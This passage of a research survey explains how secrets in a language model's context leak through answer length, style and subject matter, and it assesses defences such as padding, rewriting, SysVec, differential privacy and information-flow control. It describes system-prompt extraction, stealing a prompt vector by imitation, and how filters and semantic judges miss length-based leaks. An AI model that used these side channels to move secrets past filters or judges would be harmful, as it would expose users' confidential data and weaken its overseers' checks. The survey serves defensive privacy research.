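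The inequality allows a decoder's accuracy to rise after processing. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages. For someone with unlimited computing power, an encrypted message contains as much information as the decrypted one, but any real reader will learn far more after decryption. The paper therefore defines usable information relative to the methods available to a reader, so processing can increase it. The length decoder's slightly higher scores on three models after digit-stripping were probably chance, but a real gain would also have been consistent with the inequality.

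If a decoder's accuracy falls after number words are deleted, the information may still be there in a form that decoder can't use. Deleting words also breaks sentences, and an embedding model trained on normal prose may handle broken sentences badly. Deleting equally many words at random provides a comparison. If accuracy falls just as much, the fall isn't specific to number words.

The inequality also doesn't apply when an instruction makes the model write a new answer instead of processing an existing one. Sun and colleagues asked four smaller open models to write at most 100 words or to use plain text. The classifier's accuracy at telling the models apart fell from 96.3% to 93.0% with the length limit and to 91.4% with plain text, so the models remained recognisable. If the context contains a secret, asking for brevity could make a model leak more or less than before, whereas cutting the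 answer afterwards can only remove information.

### An invented example with six scores

Suppose researchers apply the procedure to a one-digit secret and test two decoders on 400 held-out cases. The text decoder receives the processed answers, and the length decoder receives only their lengths in characters. The scores below are invented. Chance accuracy is 10%. The floor is the minimum information, out of a possible 3.32 bits, implied by the text decoder's accuracy.

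| Version of the answers | Text decoder | Length decoder | Floor in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 62% | 38% | 1.16 |
| Digits deleted | 60% | 38% | 1.08 |
| Number words and synonyms deleted | 47% | 38% | 0.64 |
| Markup flattened | 41% | 37% | 0.48 |
| Cut to equal length | 24% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Rewritten by another model | 19% | 16% | 0.05 |

Deleting the digits leaves the text decoder with eight fewer correct guesses out of 400, which could easily be chance. If the researchers stopped there, as in the published experiment, they might conclude that the remaining 60% accuracy didn't depend on numbers. Also deleting number words lowers the score to 47%. If deleting random words instead leaves it at 59%, the decoder had probably been using the number words. The model may have repeated its secret in words or avoided it, and only counting how often the secret appears would show which.

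The length decoder's score of 38% after the second step is the clearest evidence of a side channel in the output's form. The score is far above chance, and the decoder can't have used any remaining synonyms.

The fall from 41% to 24% is ambiguous, because cutting answers to equal length also removes the content of their final paragraphs. Cutting the same share from every answer, say the last third, would also remove that content but keep long answers longer than short ones. If the score then stays near 41%, the original fall came mainly from equalising the lengths. If it drops to 24% again, the decoder probably needed the missing paragraphs.

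The text decoder is still right 19% of the time after the rewriting, in 76 cases rather than the 40 expected by chance. That is too many to be luck if the cases are independent. The subject matter probably still differs slightly between secrets, and the original answers must have contained at least this much information about the secret.

The length decoder's score rises from 10% to 16% in the last step, but this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality. The equal-length answers contained no information in their length, but they did contain some in their words, since the text decoder scored 24%. If the rewriting model uses more words for some subjects than for others, it converts differences in subject into differences in length without increasing the total information. The 16% is therefore no evidence about the length of the original answers.

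### The same model on the same system

All these tests assume that the answers differ only because of the secret. If the answers for different secrets come from different models, even a perfect test will find a difference that the secret didn't cause. This could happen by accident if a provider silently redirects requests to a newer model during the experiment, as xAI did with its retired Grok models.

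Recognising a model is much easier than recognising a digit in its context. Sun and colleagues' classifier could tell any two of their five chatbots apart at least 97% of the time. For two sizes of the same Qwen model, accuracy was between 63% and 86%. A model's settings can also be detectable from its output. The classifier identified which of five temperatures one model was running at 37.9% of the time (chance is 20%).

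The hardware and software that run a model can affect its output even if the model and its settings stay the same. Computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In an example from *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model was asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, and the probability of "yes" was 38%, 50% and 56% on three systems. The differences can be this large because the model is nearly undecided, so a tiny change in the calculation can change which answer is more likely.

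Wimbauer and colleagues used questions like this to identify a system from the text of its answers. They tested 30 combinations of four inference engines (the programs that run the model), six implementations of the attention calculation and three types of graphics processor. At a temperature of zero, they identified all three components perfectly with as few as 113 prompts. At a temperature of 0.9, with 50 answers to each prompt, they still identified the engine 76% of the time (chance is 25%) and the processor 58% of the time (chance is 33%).

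These figures probably exaggerate the danger for experiments with secrets. The researchers chose prompts that are unusually sensitive to rounding, tested only small open models and knew all the candidate systems. They say the method may not work on the private systems of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because an outsider can't build copies to learn from. But an experiment can go wrong without anyone identifying the system. If answers under one secret come from different machines than answers under another, the decoder will learn any difference that goes with the label.

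This problem is more likely with trained decoders, which can learn to use traces of the hardware, than with the untrained readers in the story experiment.

Researchers can reduce the risk by collecting the answers in random order, fixing the settings, and requesting an exact model version where the provider offers one. They can also collect two batches under the same secret at different times and train a decoder to tell them apart. If the decoder does better than chance, something other than the secret has changed.

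## What reduces the leakage

A model would leak nothing about a secret if every answer were equally likely whatever the secret was. For every prompt $p$, every answer $r$ and every pair of possible secrets $s$ and $s'$, this means

$$P(r \mid p, s) = P(r \mid p, s')$$

If the secret does not change the distribution of answers at all, the system has a property that security researchers call non-interference. An observer in the predicate inference game would then compute the same product for every candidate and could only guess. *GIF* (2026), a proposal for measuring how information flows through a language model, calls non-interference too strong a target, because any token in the context may weakly affect any later one. Fairoze and colleagues ask for an approximate version, in which the secret hardly changes the distribution.

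### Refusals, filters and judges

Refusals, output filters and judges only address disclosure of the secret, so they can't make answers to harmless requests independent of it. A filter can even create a leak. Suppose a model is keeping the number 42 secret but includes it in lists as often as any other number. If a filter discards each list that contains 42 and requests a new one, the reader receives only lists without 42, just as if the model had suppressed the number itself.

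*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a stricter judge, a separate model call that compares the proposed output with the protected records and approves it only if the two are unrelated in meaning. This judge would probably reject a story about a spiral staircase and a great lens when the secret is "lighthouse". But it would presumably approve an answer if only its length depended on the secret.

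### Keeping the secret out of the context

If a secret isn't in the context, the model's answers can't depend on it directly. OWASP recommends storing credentials and permission rules in systems the model doesn't access, and enforcing the rules with ordinary software. For example, a bank's chatbot doesn't need the transfer limit in its context, because it can submit each transfer to a program that accepts or rejects it. Customers could still find the limit by trying different amounts, but the chatbot's other answers wouldn't depend on it.

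A model can also pass on a value without seeing it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that store the result of a database query in a variable. The model sees only the variable's name and writes it where the value belongs. The software then fills in the value.

Removing the secret works for what Costa and colleagues call data-independent tasks, which the same sequence of actions can solve whatever the data contains. Sending a tax number to an accountant is one example. But a model asked to answer the most urgent message in an inbox has to read the messages to know what to do. Much of what people want from a personal assistant depends on the data in this way, so removing the secret would often make the assistant useless.

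Other text in the context may also be correlated with the secret. A profile without the note about a pregnancy might still list an appointment with a midwife, and an email that depends on that appointment would reveal something about the pregnancy.

### Fixed lengths and prepared answers

A developer who can't remove the secret can limit how much the answers are able to vary. If software cuts or pads every answer to one of $K$ lengths, the length $L$ of one answer reveals at most

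$$I(S;L) \leq H(L) \leq \log_2 K$$

bits about the secret $S$. Four lengths allow up to 2 bits per answer, and ten answers allow up to 20. Since a random digit contains only 3.32 bits, this bound wouldn't rule out recovering it from two answers. Only a single length guarantees that length reveals nothing.

When answers are padded to a few fixed sizes, where the boundaries between the sizes lie can matter more than how many sizes there are. In the invented example with answers averaging 40 and 55 tokens, an observer who sees the exact length of one answer is right 77% of the time. If the software pads answers to one of two sizes, with the boundary at the midpoint of 47.5 tokens, the observer is still right 77% of the time, because the best guess depends only on whether the answer is shorter or longer than the midpoint. With four answers, this padding lowers accuracy from 93% to 87%. If the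 boundary is at 80 tokens instead, nearly every answer gets the smaller size, and accuracy on one answer falls to about 50.3%. The bound is 1 bit in both cases.

Unlike network padding, this padding has to remain in the text the reader sees, so it makes answers wordier. Shortening answers instead loses content. The filler should be fixed text, because filler that the same model writes could depend on the secret.

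Equalising the length doesn't change the wording, style or subject matter. It would probably help most with GPT-5.4, whose secret digit Fairoze and colleagues could detect from length but not from style or embeddings. It would help less with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where the embedding decoder did even better than the length decoder. These are guesses, because the researchers say they didn't study length normalisation. They could test this on their existing answers by cutting them to a common length and retraining the decoders.

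They also didn't study output perturbation (making random changes to the answers). Random changes in length would slow an observer down, but they average out over many answers. A length offset that the software picks at random once for each deployment wouldn't average out, and the observer couldn't tell it apart from the effect of the secret. This also seems to be untested.

Choosing from a fixed set of complete answers limits what length, style and content can reveal together. A chatbot with 16 prepared answers can reveal at most 4 bits per answer. Costa and colleagues use a similar restriction inside their agents, where a separate model reads the hidden data and may return only a value of a specified type. If that type is yes or no, the value carries at most 1 bit. But the system can handle only requests whose possible answers a developer has foreseen.

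Holtzman and West measured low leakage in short jokes and in most models' essays. They weren't testing a defence, but the result fits the idea that restricted formats leak less.

### Rewriting and decoys

A developer could also have a second model, which has never seen the secret, rewrite every answer before it reaches the reader. This can't add information about the secret, but it won't remove clues in the subject matter, such as a story being about a stringed instrument.

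Evidence from related tasks suggests that paraphrasing removes only a small part of the signal. Sun and colleagues could identify which chatbot had written a text almost as well after it was paraphrased as before. A one-paragraph summary hid much more of the signal, but it is only an option if the reader can do without most of the answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether rewriting protects a secret digit or word.

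Decoy words only partly redirected thematic leakage, and the decoy itself became visible in some models' stories. Each secret word in the experiment had a fixed decoy, so an observer who knew the pairs could have inferred the secret from the decoy. A real deployment would have to choose its decoys at random. Holtzman and West describe decoys as a relatively strong intervention, but suspect that they are close to the best currently feasible.

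### Training a model to write its secret

Telling a model more forcefully to keep a number secret can increase leakage, so Fairoze and colleagues propose changing the model's training instead. If the secret comes from a small, known set, such as all two-digit codes, a developer could train the model to produce every value in the set, including the secret one, equally often.

A model hiding the code 42 would then sometimes include it in a list of random numbers. An output filter would count this as a disclosure, although a reader couldn't infer the code from it. If the developer kept the filter, it would remove the lists containing 42 and undo the training. The model would also have to learn to write the code in such lists but not when somebody asks for it.

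A model with a secret value should probably write that value as often as it would with no secret, rather than at a uniform rate. Instruction-trained models rarely choose round numbers when they have no secret, so it would stand out if a model wrote 40 in one list entry out of 100 only when 40 was its secret. Matching the ordinary rate would also leave other features, such as the length of answers, free to vary.

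Fairoze and colleagues haven't tested this training. They know of no equivalent for secrets in free text, because a developer can list all two-digit codes but not all the sentences that might describe a person's health. They suggest that training on enough different secrets might generalise, but leave this open.

### System prompts stored as vectors

*You Can’t Steal Nothing* (2025) proposes SysVec, a method that removes the text of the system prompt from the context but keeps its effect. SysVec replaces the prompt with a vector, a list of numbers that the software adds to the model's internal state at one layer. To find this vector, the researchers collect the model's answers to 800 questions with and without the prompt. They then adjust the vector until the model is more likely to produce the answers it gave with the prompt than those it gave without it.

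SysVec, which gives a model its prompt as a vector instead of text, makes it much harder to get the model to repeat its instructions. The researchers tested it on three open models with the prompts of five leaked ChatGPT applications. GPT-4o rated how closely the extracted text resembled the real prompt, on a scale from 1 to 10. The most successful attack on Llama-3-8B scored 8.43 when the prompt was ordinary text and 3.56 with SysVec. The model followed its instructions about equally well in either form, scoring 7.35 with text and 7.32 with the vector, compared with 3.49 with no prompt.

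SysVec can't close a side channel because its training makes the model answer as it would with the textual prompt. The similar scores for usefulness suggest that this training works, and the better it works, the more the answers depend on what the prompt said. If a textual prompt makes the answers longer, a vector that reproduces those answers should make them longer too.

One of the researchers' own attacks supports this. They sent 5,000 requests to a protected model, recorded its output probabilities, and trained a copy of the vector to match them. A model with the copied vector scored 6.89 for usefulness, against 7.80 for the original. Converting the copy back into text worked badly, scoring 3.35, but the attacker already had most of the prompt's function. The researchers concede that such imitation can in theory bypass any defence as long as the model follows its prompt, but say their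 attacker was unusually strong because it knew the model and could see its probabilities.

SysVec also requires access to the model's internals, which a developer who rents a commercial model doesn't have. Training took about 27 minutes per prompt on one high-end graphics processor. Updating the vector to include a fifth of the prompt that had been left out took about 15 minutes, whereas editing a text prompt takes seconds.

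### Differential privacy

Differential privacy relaxes non-interference by allowing the secret to change the probability of any output by a limited factor. A procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $A$ of possible outputs and every pair of secrets $s$ and $s'$ that it promises to protect,

$$P(R \in A \mid s) \leq e^{\varepsilon} P(R \in A \mid s') + \delta$$

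The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the factor, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the definition is the same as non-interference. Because the inequality applies to every set of outputs, it limits every decoder that reads the text, whether it uses length, punctuation or meaning.

For one of ten equally likely digits and $\delta = 0$, no decoder can be right more often than $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+9)$:

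| $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 16 | 99.9999% |

The values of $\varepsilon$ add up across answers, so ten answers with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ together give the same guarantee as one answer with $\varepsilon = 1$.

*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to sensitive text in a model's context. Software tags the sensitive items, such as names and dates, and makes a redacted version of the document. It replaces each item with the same number of placeholder tokens to preserve the document's length. For each token of the answer, the model computes probabilities from the redacted version and from each version that restores a single group of sensitive items. The software then mixes these probabilities, giving the restored versions as much weight as it can while keeping the mixture within a set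 distance of the redacted version's probabilities. For example, if a word has a probability of 2% without the sensitive items and 60% with them, giving the restored version a weight of 0.05 raises the word's probability to only 4.9%.

The researchers used Qwen 2.5 7B to paraphrase cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their attacker knew the model and the rest of the document, and had to choose the hidden item from five candidates. The table shows the results of one attack, which scores each candidate by how well it explains the paraphrase. Perplexity measures how badly a method predicts the original document, so lower is better.

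| Method | Attacker right (chance 20%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full document, with an instruction to protect privacy | 62.7% | 1.03 |
| Redacted document | 27.7% | 1.46 |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 26.0% | 1.459 |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 29.3% | 1.426 |
| DP-Prompt, an earlier method, at its most private usable setting | 28.7% | 8.44 |

Redaction provides most of the protection. The loosest setting of DP-Fusion recovers only about 8% of the perplexity that redaction loses, although Thareja and colleagues expect a larger benefit for documents with more sensitive items. The 27.7% for the redacted document presumably arises because the surrounding text made some candidates more plausible than others. It can't come from the paraphrase, because the model never saw the hidden item and the attacker already had the rest of the document.

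The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. The researchers report values of $\varepsilon$ from 16 to 66, which are too high to rule out an attacker becoming almost certain of the secret. Part of each value comes from their formula, which adds 6.9 at their settings even if the output ignores the sensitive items. The evidence of protection therefore comes from experiments with particular attacks, and a better attack might succeed.

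DP-Fusion also has to run the model at every token, once for each group of sensitive items and once for the redacted version. Its guarantee covers only tagged items, and an existing tagger missed 3.9% of the sensitive items. Thareja and colleagues didn't test decoders based on length or style, or secrets such as a passcode in a system prompt.

Other methods for private generation suit different problems. Cobb, Chadha and Jha (2025), in *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models*, run a model on private records and combine the resulting probabilities for each next token to limit any single record's influence. This is useful for producing synthetic text from many people's records, but a system prompt with one passcode has no other records to combine it with. *InvisibleInk* (2025) limits the scores from which the model draws each token, and describes an earlier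 method as requiring too much computation for large models. *DP-MIND* (2026) states that existing methods don't systematically handle contexts of a million tokens, which some commercial models now accept.

### Information-flow control for agents

Information-flow control restricts where data can go without having to recognise a secret in the text. *SPA* (2026) explains that the software labels each piece of data by how confidential it is, and gives the agent's context the combined label of everything in it. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, checks this label before an agent acts. If the context contains a confidential record that an email's recipient isn't authorised to see, the software can block the email regardless of its content.

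Applied this strictly, the method also stops side channels because the outsider receives no text, although the missing email might still suggest that the agent had read something confidential. But an assistant that has opened one confidential file can no longer write to anyone outside. *APPA* (2026) identifies this restriction as the reason agents get stuck when labels spread, and gives them permitted ways to continue. In its tests, agents kept 64% to 91% of their usefulness, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected episodes.

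FIDES hides data in variables so that fewer actions get blocked. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks that include text meant to hijack the agent. With those policies and GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent. With the policy checks switched off, its added mechanisms reduced performance by 6.3%.

Costa and colleagues guarantee what they call explicit secrecy, which prevents protected data from flowing directly into an action that an outsider can see. They regard non-interference as too restrictive. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover indirect influence, such as a stored memory that makes a permitted email longer. The tests of FIDES and APPA counted successful attacks, and nobody seems to have trained a decoder on the messages these systems allow through.

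*GIF* comes closer to measuring such influence. It slightly changes the internal representation of one passage in the context and measures how much the output probabilities shift. A large shift means the passage has a strong influence, and a policy can then intervene. Because the method measures probabilities rather than meaning, it could in principle detect an effect on length. But the threshold for intervening would have to be very low, because a single ordinary answer may leak only a few thousandths of a bit about a secret digit.
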